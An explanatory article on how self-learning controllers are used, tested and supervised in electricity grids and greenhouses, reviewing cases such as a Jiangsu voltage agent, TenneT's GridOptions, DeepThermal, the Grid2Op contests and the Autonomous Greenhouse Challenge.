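# Self-learning controllers in power grids and farming: how they fail, and how operators can test and supervise them

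## How grids and farms are controlled, and what a self-learning controller adds

A self-learning controller is software that operates equipment using a rule that a learning algorithm fitted to recorded data or simulated experience, rather than a rule that an engineer wrote. Some power grids, power plants, greenhouses and farm machines now use self-learning controllers, either to run equipment or to advise the people who run it. Grids and farms have long depended on large numbers of automatic controllers, most of them simple, and a self-learning controller usually takes over only one of their tasks. That task largely determines how much harm the controller can do and how long people have to notice a problem.

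### The control loop

A grower sets a greenhouse heater to 18 °C, and a sensor reads 16 °C. The controller compares the two and opens a valve, hot water runs through the pipes, the air warms, and the next reading starts the cycle again. The measurement, target, action and equipment together form what engineers call a control loop. Similar loops, with different sensors and machinery, keep a generator at its set speed and a tractor on its planned path.

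A heater's pipes keep giving off heat after the valve closes, so a controller that waits for 18 °C before closing the valve will overshoot. Control loops also interfere with one another. For example, opening the roof vents to shed humidity lets out heat and carbon dioxide that the grower has paid for.

Control software can run in advisory mode, where it proposes an action and a person decides whether to carry it out, or in closed loop, where its actions reach the equipment without a person approving each one. The mode has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A crude thermostat wired to a valve has more direct control over equipment than a neural network whose output only appears on a screen.

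### Layers of control, from milliseconds to a day ahead

A power grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. The frequency of the alternating current (nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America) falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption.

Large power stations fail daily, according to NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from North America's grid reliability body. When one fails, the heavy rotors of the remaining generators slow down and release stored energy, which helps cover the shortfall for a few seconds. Governors, which NERC compares to cruise control in a car, sense the lower frequency and feed more energy to the turbines. This primary control stops the fall but does not bring the frequency back to normal. Secondary control restores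 it over the following minutes, using a central computer that typically polls its measurements every two to six seconds and sends generators new output targets. Operators also reschedule plants, over a longer period, so that reserves are ready for the next failure. Under the 2017 text of the European law on EUR-Lex, the first reserve must be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe and 10 seconds in Great Britain, and the time to restore frequency is 15 minutes.

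Protection relays work separately from these controls. A relay disconnects a line or a plant when current or voltage leaves a set range, sometimes within milliseconds, regardless of how that affects the rest of the grid.

Voltage control spans more than one layer. Operators and plants control voltage largely through reactive power, which flows back and forth in each cycle and delivers no net energy. The simulations in *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) use response times of 20 milliseconds for fast electronic compensators, 100 milliseconds for plant set points, and 30 seconds for manually switched equipment. The simulated relays trip after a delay of zero to one second. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 motivated the paper. High voltage tripped generating plants, each trip removed equipment that had been holding the voltage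 down, and the system collapsed about 30 seconds after the first trip. The official report, as cited in the paper, concluded that manual voltage control was too slow in the last 38 seconds.

Planning is the slowest part of grid control. *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (2025) describes a typical scheme, with decisions on slow-starting generators every four hours, on faster generators every hour, and on batteries and renewable plants every 15 minutes.

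Response times on farms span nearly the same range. A tractor moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers 2.8 metres every second, so its braking falls in the same time range as the grid's relays. Irrigation can often wait a day because soil holds water, but plants in small pots or soilless gutters have far less in reserve. The farm figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates and vary with weather, livestock and crop.

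| Task | Time in which control has to act | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid protection | Milliseconds to about 1 second | Relays and circuit breakers |
| Grid frequency, primary | Seconds to 1 minute | Governors, batteries |
| Grid frequency, secondary | 1 to 10 minutes | Central computer, generators |
| Grid voltage | 20 milliseconds to minutes | Compensators, plant set points, manual switching |
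| Dispatch and line overloads | Minutes to hours | Operators, market software |
| Grid planning | Hours to a day ahead | Schedules for generators |
| Driverless tractor | Fractions of a second | Steering, brakes |
| Barn ventilation | Minutes | Fans, air inlets |
| Greenhouse climate | Minutes to half an hour | Heating, vents, carbon dioxide supply |
| Irrigation | Hours to days | Pumps, valves |

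*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (Dall'Anese, Simpson-Porco and colleagues, 2026) calls this separation by speed the foundation of grid operation, because it lets engineers treat stabilising, regulating and economic scheduling as separate problems. The separation also limits what any one controller can do. Much of the research on learned grid control uses simulators that advance in five-minute steps. A controller on that cycle would have made at most one decision between the first trip in Spain and the collapse. It could have helped only by leaving the grid in a safer condition beforehand.

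### The N-1 rule and congestion

Grid operators do that kind of preparation under the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the EU's rulebook for running transmission grids, requires the remaining equipment to keep running within its operating limits after such a loss.

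Suppose three identical lines carry power from a windy coast to a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). At a total of 240 MW, each line carries 80 MW, which is within its limit. If lightning disables one line, the other two must carry 120 MW each, because power divides itself among the remaining paths according to physics and nobody can steer it elsewhere. The two lines heat up and sag, and if a relay disconnects one of them, the full 240 MW flows to the last line. The safe limit for the three lines together is therefore 200 MW, the most that any two of them can carry.

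Under the regulation, the coast at 240 MW is in an "alert state" if no available remedy would be enough after the loss. If the operator has a sufficient remedy ready, the rules allow the lines to carry more. When a learned controller supplies that remedy, the grid's security depends partly on the controller, and its failure is a second loss on top of the first. The regulation treats several simultaneous losses from a common cause separately, as exceptional contingencies.

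If the wind farms could produce 240 MW and the lines can safely carry only 200 MW, the route is congested. Operators usually respond with redispatch, in which generators on the coast produce 40 MW less and generators near the city produce 40 MW more. This costs money. Operators can also switch lines in and out, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that power takes another path. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, describe the cost of such switching as negligible by comparison. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, illustrate it with a toy grid of four substations and lines rated at 210 MW, where splitting the connections at one substation relieves an overloaded line.

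Finding the right switch is the hard part because a substation can be arranged in so many ways. Marchesini and colleagues count 63 distinct arrangements for a substation with seven elements that can each be attached to either of two bars, and a single large substation can have more than 65,000. Since 2019 the French transmission operator RTE has set this problem to researchers in a series of competitions, Learning to Run a Power Network, which encouraged the use of reinforcement learning.

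### Three ways to choose an action

The simplest controller is a fixed rule, such as "heat on below 17 °C, off above 19 °C". Anyone can read the rule and predict what it will do. But it does not use weather forecasts, even when frost is expected that night.

Model predictive control plans ahead using a set of equations for how a greenhouse responds to heat, ventilation and weather. At each step, the controller searches for the sequence of actions that gives the best result over the next few hours, carries out only the first, then takes new measurements and searches again. The search includes limits on temperature and on how fast a valve may move. The method needs a sufficiently accurate model and a computer that can finish the calculation before the next action is due.

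Reinforcement learning does most of its work earlier. During training the software tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its rule so that it collects as much as possible of a numerical reward. The vocabulary, which van der Sar and colleagues set out for power engineers, is short:

- The state is the snapshot of the system on which the controller bases its choice, such as temperature, humidity and weather, or the loading of every line.
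- The action is what the controller does next.
- The reward is a number that scores the result of a step.
- The policy is the learned rule that turns the state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action.

The return adds up the rewards still to come and gives later ones less weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, usually just below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

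The choice of γ affects how the reward is designed. In *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control*, Msaad, Harraway and McAllister (2025) trained a policy to grow lettuce in a simulated greenhouse over 40 days, in half-hour steps, with γ at 0.95. At that setting, a reward one day away counts for about 8.5 per cent of the same reward now, and the sale of the crop at day 40 counts for practically nothing. They therefore rewarded each step with the value of that half-hour's growth, minus the cost of heat and carbon dioxide and a penalty for leaving the permitted climate. The penalty for temperature is half a cent per square metre for every degree outside the band of 10 to 20 °C.

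Msaad and colleagues then compared the learned policy with model predictive control on the same task. When the model was perfectly accurate, the policy earned clearly less profit and total reward, which they attributed to its difficulty in handling the limits. When they varied the greenhouse's physical parameters at random by up to 5 per cent, the policy made more profit than model predictive control with a short planning horizon, but its total reward was still lower. Total reward is profit minus the penalties for leaving the permitted climate, so the policy must have gone outside that climate for longer or by a wider margin. If a limit is included in training only as a penalty, the policy can exceed it when the gain outweighs the penalty.

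This single study does not settle which method is better. It used the weather of 40 late-winter days at one Dutch greenhouse, in a simulator where every controller knew the weather and the weight of the crop exactly, and Msaad and colleagues say that their policy performed less well than they had expected. Their best results at short horizons came from a hybrid, in which the learned policy accounted for long-term effects and model predictive control chose each action. Such a hybrid counts as a self-learning controller because part of its rule for choosing actions came from training, while model predictive control with hand-written equations and goals does not.

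### What counts as a self-learning controller

Controllers described as "self-learning" often do not change as they work. The lettuce policy, for example, finished training before its evaluation began. A policy that no longer changes in service, unless someone retrains and reinstalls it, is called a frozen policy. A controller that keeps learning can adapt to an ageing boiler or a new crop variety, but the rule in service next month may differ from the rule the operator tested. Product descriptions do not always make clear which kind is on offer, so buyers should ask.

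Many products sold as artificial intelligence in these sectors are forecasters rather than controllers. They predict demand, sunshine or crop growth, and leave the choice of action to a person or to other software. The tools that ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes as in use are forecasters. ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity demand, uses them to forecast how much charge batteries hold and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, up to a week ahead. The white paper lists reinforcement learning only among possible uses. A bad forecast can still lead to a bad decision, but it affects the equipment only through the person or software that acts on it.

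A language-model assistant is a different kind of tool, which answers questions and drafts recommendations in ordinary language. ERCOT sees a use for such assistants in searching operating guidelines and suggesting adjustments to operators during emergencies, but warns that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. The assistant works in advisory mode as long as a person decides whether to act on its output. If its output goes straight to a breaker or a valve, it is acting as a controller and needs the same scrutiny as one, whatever the vendor calls it.

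### Why operators want learned control, and why mistakes are costly

Grids are under pressure mainly because the mix of supply and demand is changing. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that energy consumption in the Netherlands will grow by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2033, while the share of sources that operators can turn up and down falls by about 40 per cent. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, which changes the flows on power lines. New kinds of demand add to the pressure. Albustami and colleagues report that protection systems disconnected about 1,500 MW of data-centre load after a fault in July 2024.

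Control-room staff often rely on experience to solve these problems in real time, because detailed simulation takes too long. ERCOT limits the scope of its real-time security studies for the same reason. A trained policy can propose an action almost at once because the heavy computation was done in advance. Limited staffing is another reason to consider learned control. ERCOT lists workforce constraints among the power industry's difficulties, and on a farm one experienced grower cannot watch every greenhouse through the night. But learned control still requires skilled staff, and ERCOT reports that few of its own are ready to build and use machine-learning tools.

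Despite these attractions, a controller on a grid or farm is harder to stop safely than an office program, and its mistakes are harder to undo. When an office program misbehaves, someone can stop it, restore yesterday's files and start again. When a grid controller is switched off, demand continues, and another controller or a person has to take the next action. In a closed barn, stopping the fans may be the worst action available. Operators also cannot undo an action once its effects have spread. Reconnecting a line can take only moments, but it does not reverse the trips that followed the line's loss, and later heating does not revive a crop that froze overnight.

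Learning by trial and error is difficult on such systems because training depends on restarts. In the simulator that Marchesini and colleagues use, an episode ends when demand goes unmet or part of the grid splits off, and the software then starts a new one. A working grid or a growing crop cannot be restarted this way, so developers do most of the training on a model of the equipment and only afterwards use the policy on the real system.

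## Self-learning controllers in electricity systems

Developers have trained many policies for electricity systems in simulators, but few of those policies have controlled real equipment. The table lists the main cases, from live control at the top to pure simulation at the bottom.

| System | Operator | Task | Method | Authority | Measured result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
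| Commercial cooling control (2022) | Two commercial sites | Cooling | Reinforcement learning | Closed loop, in live experiments | About 9% and 13% less energy | The developers |
| DeepThermal (2021) | Four coal plants in China | Combustion | Reinforcement learning from plant records | Advisory | Efficiency up by at most 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points | The developers |
| GridOptions (2024) | TenneT, Netherlands | Day-ahead switching | Optimisation, no learned policy | Advisory | Load on congested lines often 10–20% lower | TenneT and its partners |
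| Jiangsu voltage agent (2019) | State Grid Jiangsu, China | Voltage and line losses | Reinforcement learning (soft actor-critic) | Set points computed from live data, no reported execution | Losses 3.6% lower, by calculation | The developers, including utility staff |
| East China agent (2025) | A provincial control centre | Voltage, losses and line flows | Reinforcement learning (soft actor-critic) | Tests on recorded grid data | Losses about 1% lower, by calculation | The developers |
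| Winner of the 2022 grid contest | None | Congestion | Reinforcement learning plus an optimiser | Simulation only | Survival rate of 82%, against 75% with redispatch alone | The developers |

In every row, the figure comes from people who helped build the system. Developers also use "deployed" loosely, to describe software that controls equipment, software that advises an operator, and software that merely runs on a computer in the control centre.

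### The voltage agent in Jiangsu

In November 2019 engineers installed a learned voltage controller in the control centre of State Grid Jiangsu, a provincial utility in eastern China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) calls the controller an agent, the usual research term for software that applies a policy. It was meant to keep voltages around the city of Zhangjiagang between 0.97 and 1.07 times their nominal value and to cut the energy lost in the lines by at least 0.5 per cent. The area has 45 substations, about 100 lines and five power plants.

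The control centre's energy management system collects measurements from the whole grid and produces a snapshot of the grid every five minutes. The agent takes in the voltages and phase angles at the substations and the active and reactive power on each line, typically 300 to 500 numbers in all. It returns one voltage set point for each power plant in less than 20 milliseconds.

Soft actor-critic, the training method, uses one neural network (the actor) to choose actions and others (the critics) to estimate the return each action will bring. It searches for the policy that maximises the expected value of

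Σ [rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ))]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy π spreads its choices in state sₜ. The weight α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. The entropy term keeps the software trying different set points during training, so it does not settle too early on the first ones that work.

Security came first in the reward. Set points that left a voltage or a line outside its limits earned a negative reward. Those that cleared every violation and reduced losses earned 50 points plus 10 for each percentage point of reduction, so a 3.6 per cent cut earned about 86. An increase in losses of 2 per cent or more brought a penalty of 100 points. In each training episode the software worked on a single snapshot of the grid, and a power-flow program calculated the effect of every attempt. The policy therefore learned to repair the grid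 as it stood at one moment, and earned no reward for preparing it for the next hour.

Diao and colleagues collected 7,249 snapshots between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020. They report that the agent gave valid set points in 99.41 per cent of cases and reduced losses by an average of 3.64 per cent. In the 1,019 snapshots with voltage violations, the agent cleared the violations completely in 1,014 and improved the other five.

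These effects were calculated, and the paper does not report that operators or equipment carried out the agent's proposals. Its conclusion describes the work as numerical simulation, although one sentence elsewhere describes the agent as adjusting set points every five minutes. A separate pilot, then under way, aimed for closed-loop switching of capacitors and reactors in one small zone. The agent was therefore in advisory mode at most, and may have been in shadow mode, in which software runs on live data and staff record its choices without carrying them out.

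The test was also lenient. As the paper describes it, the team added two more copies of the data, shuffled everything, and set aside 20 per cent for testing. About 96 per cent of the test snapshots would therefore have had at least one identical copy in the training data, so high scores are weak evidence of how the policy would handle situations not included in its training.

The team kept training the policy. It ran three training processes side by side, updated them twice a week, and used the best model.

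A later project used the same method in a provincial control centre in East China, where conventional automatic voltage control already ran around the clock. *Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports that the learned policy, acting on top of that system, cleared all voltage violations in the test snapshots and cut losses by about 1 per cent on average. The gain may be smaller than in Jiangsu because the existing control had already achieved part of it, though the two grids also differ. A second policy adjusted up to 150 generators to hold five busy transmission corridors below 90 per cent of their limits. It succeeded within three rounds of adjustment, again with a power-flow program calculating the outcome. More than five years after the Jiangsu installation, the published evidence for this method on a transmission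 grid was still limited to calculated effects.

### GridOptions, which plans without learning

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has given its operators a tool called GridOptions that recommends ways of rearranging substations to relieve congestion (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024, *GridOptions Tool*). The tool is based on optimisation and is not a self-learning controller, although the paper lists artificial intelligence among its keywords.

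The first version covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have multiplied. Each substation has busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines and transformers attach, and a switch called a coupler that joins or separates them. Operators assess the next day's grid in the evening and can wait about an hour for advice. In its full form, the calculation has four steps:

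1. The software calculates the load on every line for each permitted arrangement and each time step of the next day, both with the grid intact and after each single loss under the N-1 rule. A simplified model of power flow makes this fast enough.
2. It keeps the arrangements that stay within limits for the longest stretches of the day.
3. It treats the day as a network of possible moves from one arrangement to the next, each with a cost for line loading and switching, and finds the cheapest path through it. Repeating the search with many different cost weightings produces plans with different trade-offs.
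4. It groups similar plans, keeps about 20 to 30, and checks them with the full power-flow software that TenneT uses in daily operation.

The operator compares the plans on a screen and chooses one. For the first deployment, TenneT simplified the process by having engineers run the search on past days and give the control room a fixed shortlist, which the engineers might revise once a month. The software checks only those plans against the next day's forecast. This saves computing time and spares operators a new set of unfamiliar plans every evening.

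Viebahn and colleagues report that simple switching plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. With that reduction, a line that would carry 120 per cent of its limit after a fault would carry 96 to 108 per cent, so switching will sometimes remove the need for redispatch and sometimes only reduce it. They left a systematic comparison over many congested days to a later article.

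TenneT has since strengthened the optimisation. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that groups consecutive hours with the same arrangement into blocks. This leaves few enough combinations for a computer to examine every one within set limits on switching and complexity. Once the line loads were known, the method took less than three minutes to find all the best trade-offs for one highly congested day. An evolutionary search, which improves a pool of candidate plans by trial, had missed some that needed few switches and had no calculated overload.

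Learned policies have difficulty competing with this exact method because their main advantage is fast decisions, which are of little use to a planner with an hour to spare. Groeneveld and colleagues offer their exact results as a benchmark for learning-based methods, and researchers now have to show what those methods add on larger grids or closer to real time. The benchmark is limited because the simplified model does not establish that voltages will be acceptable or that the grid will remain stable.

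### Coal plants and cooling systems

Developers have given learned policies more influence over equipment inside individual plants. In a coal-fired unit, air carries powdered coal into the furnace at 20 to 48 points, and the unit's efficiency depends on 70 to 100 valve positions and other settings. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to choose those settings and installed it in four Chinese power stations.

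DeepThermal works in advisory mode, although its makers describe it as a control system. A control-room screen shows each setting's current value with the recommended value beneath it, in red or yellow where the two differ widely, and the operator decides what to change.

Zhan and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded data alone, because they could not let the software experiment on a working furnace. They had one to two years of readings from each plant, in some cases from more than 800 sensors. These records cover only the actions that human operators chose. If a policy departs from what operators usually did, the data do not show what would happen, and the policy may select actions that look better only because a prediction is wrong.

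To limit this, the team first trained a neural network to predict how the plant would respond to an action, then restricted how far the policy could rely on it. They discarded any prediction that changed a great deal when they added small disturbances to the inputs. They also reduced the reward for situations that were rare in the records:

adjusted reward = r / (1 + κ(l − p))

In this formula, r is the predicted reward, p is an estimate of how common the situation is in the records, l is the threshold below which the reduction applies, and the constant κ sets how severe the reduction is. The method handled safety limits, such as those on furnace pressure and steam temperature, by capping the expected total of violations over time. Individual violations can still occur under this cap, so the operator remains the final check.

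In tests lasting roughly one to two hours, efficiency peaked at 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points above its starting value. The developers estimate that a gain of half a per cent in a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But the tests compared each plant only with itself an hour earlier and reported the highest gain. Operators might have achieved part of the improvement without the recommendations by watching the furnace just as closely, but nobody tested this. Short tests also reveal little about the effects of equipment wear, which the developers planned to address by retraining the policy every few months. Anyone who cites DeepThermal as a precedent should ask the four plants whether they still use it and check a year of their coal records.

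Cooling is the clearest example of closed-loop control. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran live experiments at two commercial sites. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other, and lists the main difficulties as evaluation, learning from recorded data and respecting limits. Cooling is a comparatively low-risk place to start because a bad decision affects one building rather than a region. However, live experiments are weaker evidence than years of service would be.

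Older and larger claims need more caution. In 2016 Google reported that following a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy it used to cool its data centres by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and others, which reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. These figures do not transfer to other sites, because the possible saving depends on how well the previous controls were set.

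### The grid contests and the Grid2Op simulator

Most research on learned control of transmission grids has used simulators. The main one is Grid2Op, which the French operator RTE created for its Learning to Run a Power Network contests. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the simulator. At each five-minute step, Grid2Op gives the agent the power flows, the generation and demand, and how the grid is connected, then calculates the effect of the agent's action. Because Grid2Op is open source, anyone can work on the problem without a utility's confidential data.

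The first contest, in 2019, used a standard test grid with 14 nodes. Its organisers wanted controllers that would leave the grid alone when it needed no intervention. According to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), the organisers therefore included some scenarios with no overloads and others with overloads that would disappear without action.

In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent on one carefully chosen scenario for the same small grid. The agent then kept the grid running for a simulated week in 965 of 1,000 other scenarios. That was a good result for such a simple method, but a real grid with the same weekly failure rate would fail nearly twice a year.

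As the contests moved to larger grids, agents achieved similar success with quite different behaviour. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) compares three of the best agents from a later round. Across the same scenarios, two of them made 299 and 296 substation changes, and the third made 173. Each also used some substations that the others used less or not at all. An operator can therefore tell little from a contest score about which switches a controller will use, or how often.

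The fourth contest, *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), added a large share of renewable generation and several batteries. The winning entry combined a learned policy for switching with a conventional optimiser for redispatch, on a simulated grid of 118 substations. It acted only when the grid was in trouble, and it simulated candidate actions before choosing one. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, report a survival rate of 82 per cent, against 75 per cent for redispatch alone, with redispatch costs 60 per cent lower.

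They then adapted the software to plan a day ahead. At a middle setting, its plan needed about a fifth as much redispatch as a redispatch-only plan and left less congestion. Switching alone left more than seven times as much congestion as redispatch alone. Most switching plans still helped when the wind differed from the forecast, but a minority made overloads much worse. Fuxjäger and colleagues expected smaller savings on real grids and wrote that there was "still a long way to a real control room".

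In the contests, a single agent observed the whole grid and issued every command, but real grids divide control among regions and companies. Marchesini and colleagues worked with transmission operators to build MARL2Grid-TR, which uses RTE's simulation platform to test this harder problem. Several policies each control some of the substations or generators, and the tester can restrict how much of the grid each policy observes. An action that solves a problem in one policy's part of the grid can therefore cause an overload in another's.

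In the 2026 results, existing multi-agent methods struggled when they had to coordinate with partial information, plan over long periods and keep within hard physical limits. Earlier contest victories are therefore poor evidence that several learned controllers could share a grid safely. An operator with one controller in one region has a simpler task but still has to fit in with the decisions of neighbouring control rooms.

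### Language-model assistants

Language models entered this field as assistants to operators. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, which it describes as a "reasoning co-pilot" for power-system operators. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and GridMind answers it by coordinating analyses run with established engineering tools.

GridMind is a laboratory research system, and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is more cautious about relying on such assistants for critical tasks. An assistant is less likely to get the arithmetic wrong when established software does the calculations. It can still run the wrong study or describe the result badly, so operators need to see which calculation it ran and on what data.

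### How far utilities have gone

Published work up to late 2026 contains no clear case of a transmission operator letting a learned policy run part of a high-voltage grid in closed loop. Utilities may use more than they publish, and the outcome of the Jiangsu pilot could change this assessment. TenneT's most recent planning method is an exact calculation. In the United States, Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes using AI to coordinate batteries, solar equipment and inverters, but those tests are taking place in a laboratory.

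Utilities and their partners give mostly practical reasons. In Jiangsu, the difficulties included poor data, too few useful training examples, and connecting new software to a control centre without interrupting its work. The team also had to keep the agent effective over time and coordinate it with human operators. ERCOT reports a shortage of staff who can build and use such tools. At TenneT, operators must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar switching plan before they apply it.

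That last requirement is especially hard for a learned policy to meet because its decisions are difficult to audit. An operator can trace a GridOptions plan back to the line loads and costs behind it. Judging by its settings, the Jiangsu agent uses a network with roughly 20,000 to 50,000 fitted numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason an engineer could check. An operator can use a power-flow calculation to check whether a proposed set point is acceptable now, but not to find out why the policy chose it or what it will choose in a different situation.

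Other researchers cannot repeat the East China team's tests because the rules on operational data forbid the team from publishing its data. Within a utility, anyone investigating a bad action would need the exact snapshot the policy received and the exact version in service at the time. An agent updated twice a week can go through about a hundred versions in a year.

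## Self-learning controllers and driverless machines on farms

Software has operated with more autonomy in greenhouses than on transmission grids. In Dutch research greenhouses, algorithms have controlled the heating, lamps and irrigation of real crops in closed loop for more than two months. Commercial growers mostly use narrower tools. Livestock barns rely largely on programmed automation, and driverless tractors use learning mainly to recognise obstacles.

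### How a learned greenhouse controller works

In a modern greenhouse, the grower enters set points for temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide into a climate computer, which moves the vents, valves and screens to reach them. A learned controller usually chooses the set points in place of the grower and sends them to the climate computer, which still operates the equipment by conventional control.

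The lettuce policy that Msaad and colleagues trained in a simulator is a simple example. Every half hour it receives the indoor temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide level, the weather outside, the weight of the crop, the time since growing began and its own previous settings. It then adjusts the heating, ventilation and carbon dioxide supply, each by at most a tenth of its full range. Closed vents therefore take at least five hours to open fully, which gives a person or an alarm time to catch a mistake but also slows the response to a sudden change in the weather. Growers have no direct reading of the crop's weight, so a controller in a real greenhouse has to estimate growth from cameras or a crop model.

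High-tech greenhouses also have lamps, fogging, an energy screen that holds in heat and a blackout screen that blocks light. Most of these devices affect several conditions at once. Lamps, for example, warm the air as well as lighting the crop. Some limits on their use are unrelated to the crop's climate. In the 2024 trial described in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the algorithms had to close the blackout screen from 20:00 to midnight to limit light pollution, and keep it open from 10:00 to 14:00 so that the pollinating bumblebees could find their way back to the hive.

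A greenhouse controller runs so many linked devices that a high score in simulation does not show how the controller earned it. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) addresses this problem by auditing the parts of the reward. Much of the research has been tested only in simulation. For instance, *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a hybrid of reinforcement learning and model predictive control on a detailed tomato model, where fruit develops too slowly for a short planning horizon to capture its value.

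### The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

The main evidence from real crops comes from a competition that Wageningen University & Research has run in the Netherlands since 2018. Each team remotely controls a 96-square-metre compartment with equipment like that in commercial greenhouses, and the main measure of success is net profit.

*Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2019) describes the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which five teams grew cucumbers for four months. The winning team harvested 6 per cent more saleable cucumbers and made 17 per cent more profit than a group of experienced growers, according to *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020).

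That later paper covers the second edition, a six-month crop of cherry tomatoes. All five teams made more profit than the Dutch growers who ran the comparison compartment. The winners' profit was €6.86 per square metre and the growers' was €3.10. The growers' harvest was among the largest, but they used the most heat and had the highest labour costs, partly because they doubled the number of stems late in the season to get more fruit.

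Several features of the trial make that gap hard to apply to a commercial greenhouse. The organisers announced the pricing rules in advance, so the teams could optimise for them, whereas a commercial grower has to guess what energy and tomatoes will cost in three months. The growers in the trial also lost access to their compartment when the pandemic began and had to work through a university staff member, according to Wageningen University & Research's *Artificial intelligence beats grower in Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge 2019/2020*. Only one compartment followed each strategy, so nobody can tell how much of the difference was luck.

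The teams in the trial combined rules written by experts with forecasting models, and some added reinforcement learning or imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's decisions. The trial therefore did not test reinforcement learning on its own. Greenhouse staff still pruned and harvested the plants.

In the third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, teams grew lettuce using algorithms that Wageningen University & Research describes as fully autonomous (*Familiar face leads team Koala to win the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge*). The organisers ran the reference greenhouse themselves, according to Urban Ag News.

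The fourth edition, in autumn 2024, was the strictest test of autonomy. The crop was a dwarf tomato, which staff harvest all at once. Twelve days after planting, the teams lost access to their software, and from then on the algorithms chose the climate, watering, pot spacing and harvest date. The organisers, Maree and colleagues, entered their own algorithm as the reference, so the results do not compare the algorithms with human growers.

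| Algorithm | Average pots per square metre | Days to harvest | Net profit, € per square metre per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | 39.7 | 70 | 0.34 |
| MuGrow | 33.1 | 70 | 0.18 |
| Trigger | 33.4 | 80 | 0.13 |
| Reference (organisers) | 25.3 | 74 | 0.13 |
| Agrifusion | 25.0 | 78 | 0.12 |
| Tomatonuts | 23.0 | 80 | 0.04 |

Every algorithm made a profit under the trial's prices, which left out labour and transport. The winner led mainly because it kept the pots close together until late in the season. By then the plants had grown into one another and staff had trouble moving them. In several compartments the lower leaves turned yellow and the stems grew thin. The profit formula did not include these defects, but a nursery selling potted plants would have lost money on them.

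All six algorithms harvested too late. Maree and colleagues calculate that picking 5 to 11 days earlier would have raised profit by 17 per cent for the winner and by 50 per cent for the runner-up. An overhead camera captured little of the fruit lower down, and the scoring penalised an early harvest more than a late one, so waiting was safer.

The software ran for over two months without crashing, although data sometimes arrived late and sensors lost their connections. As a simple precaution, the climate computer received set points for several days ahead, so it had instructions to follow if the link failed.

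In the most serious failure, Trigger's algorithm stopped irrigation altogether and the team had to step in. The algorithm estimated the plants' need for water from pots on a weighing scale, and it misinterpreted the change in the number of pots when staff spaced out the crop. Two teams also overrode their algorithms' harvest dates. Greenhouse staff regularly inspected the compartments and did the repairs, and the teams chose biological pest controls each week. A grower who wants to repeat the result would also need people to do this work.

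Maree and colleagues know of no other full trials of autonomous growing on real crops outside the challenge. The 2024 results are good evidence that software can run a crop, but the teams kept the inner workings of their algorithms secret, so we can't tell from the results how much of that software was learned.

### What growers can buy

Commercial greenhouses have automated much less. In Wageningen University & Research's *Winner of the 4th Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge announced* (2025), project leader Silke Hemming says, "No grower has fully automated this process." She adds that growers already use autonomous control for single tasks such as temperature. The university planned a fifth challenge for 2026.

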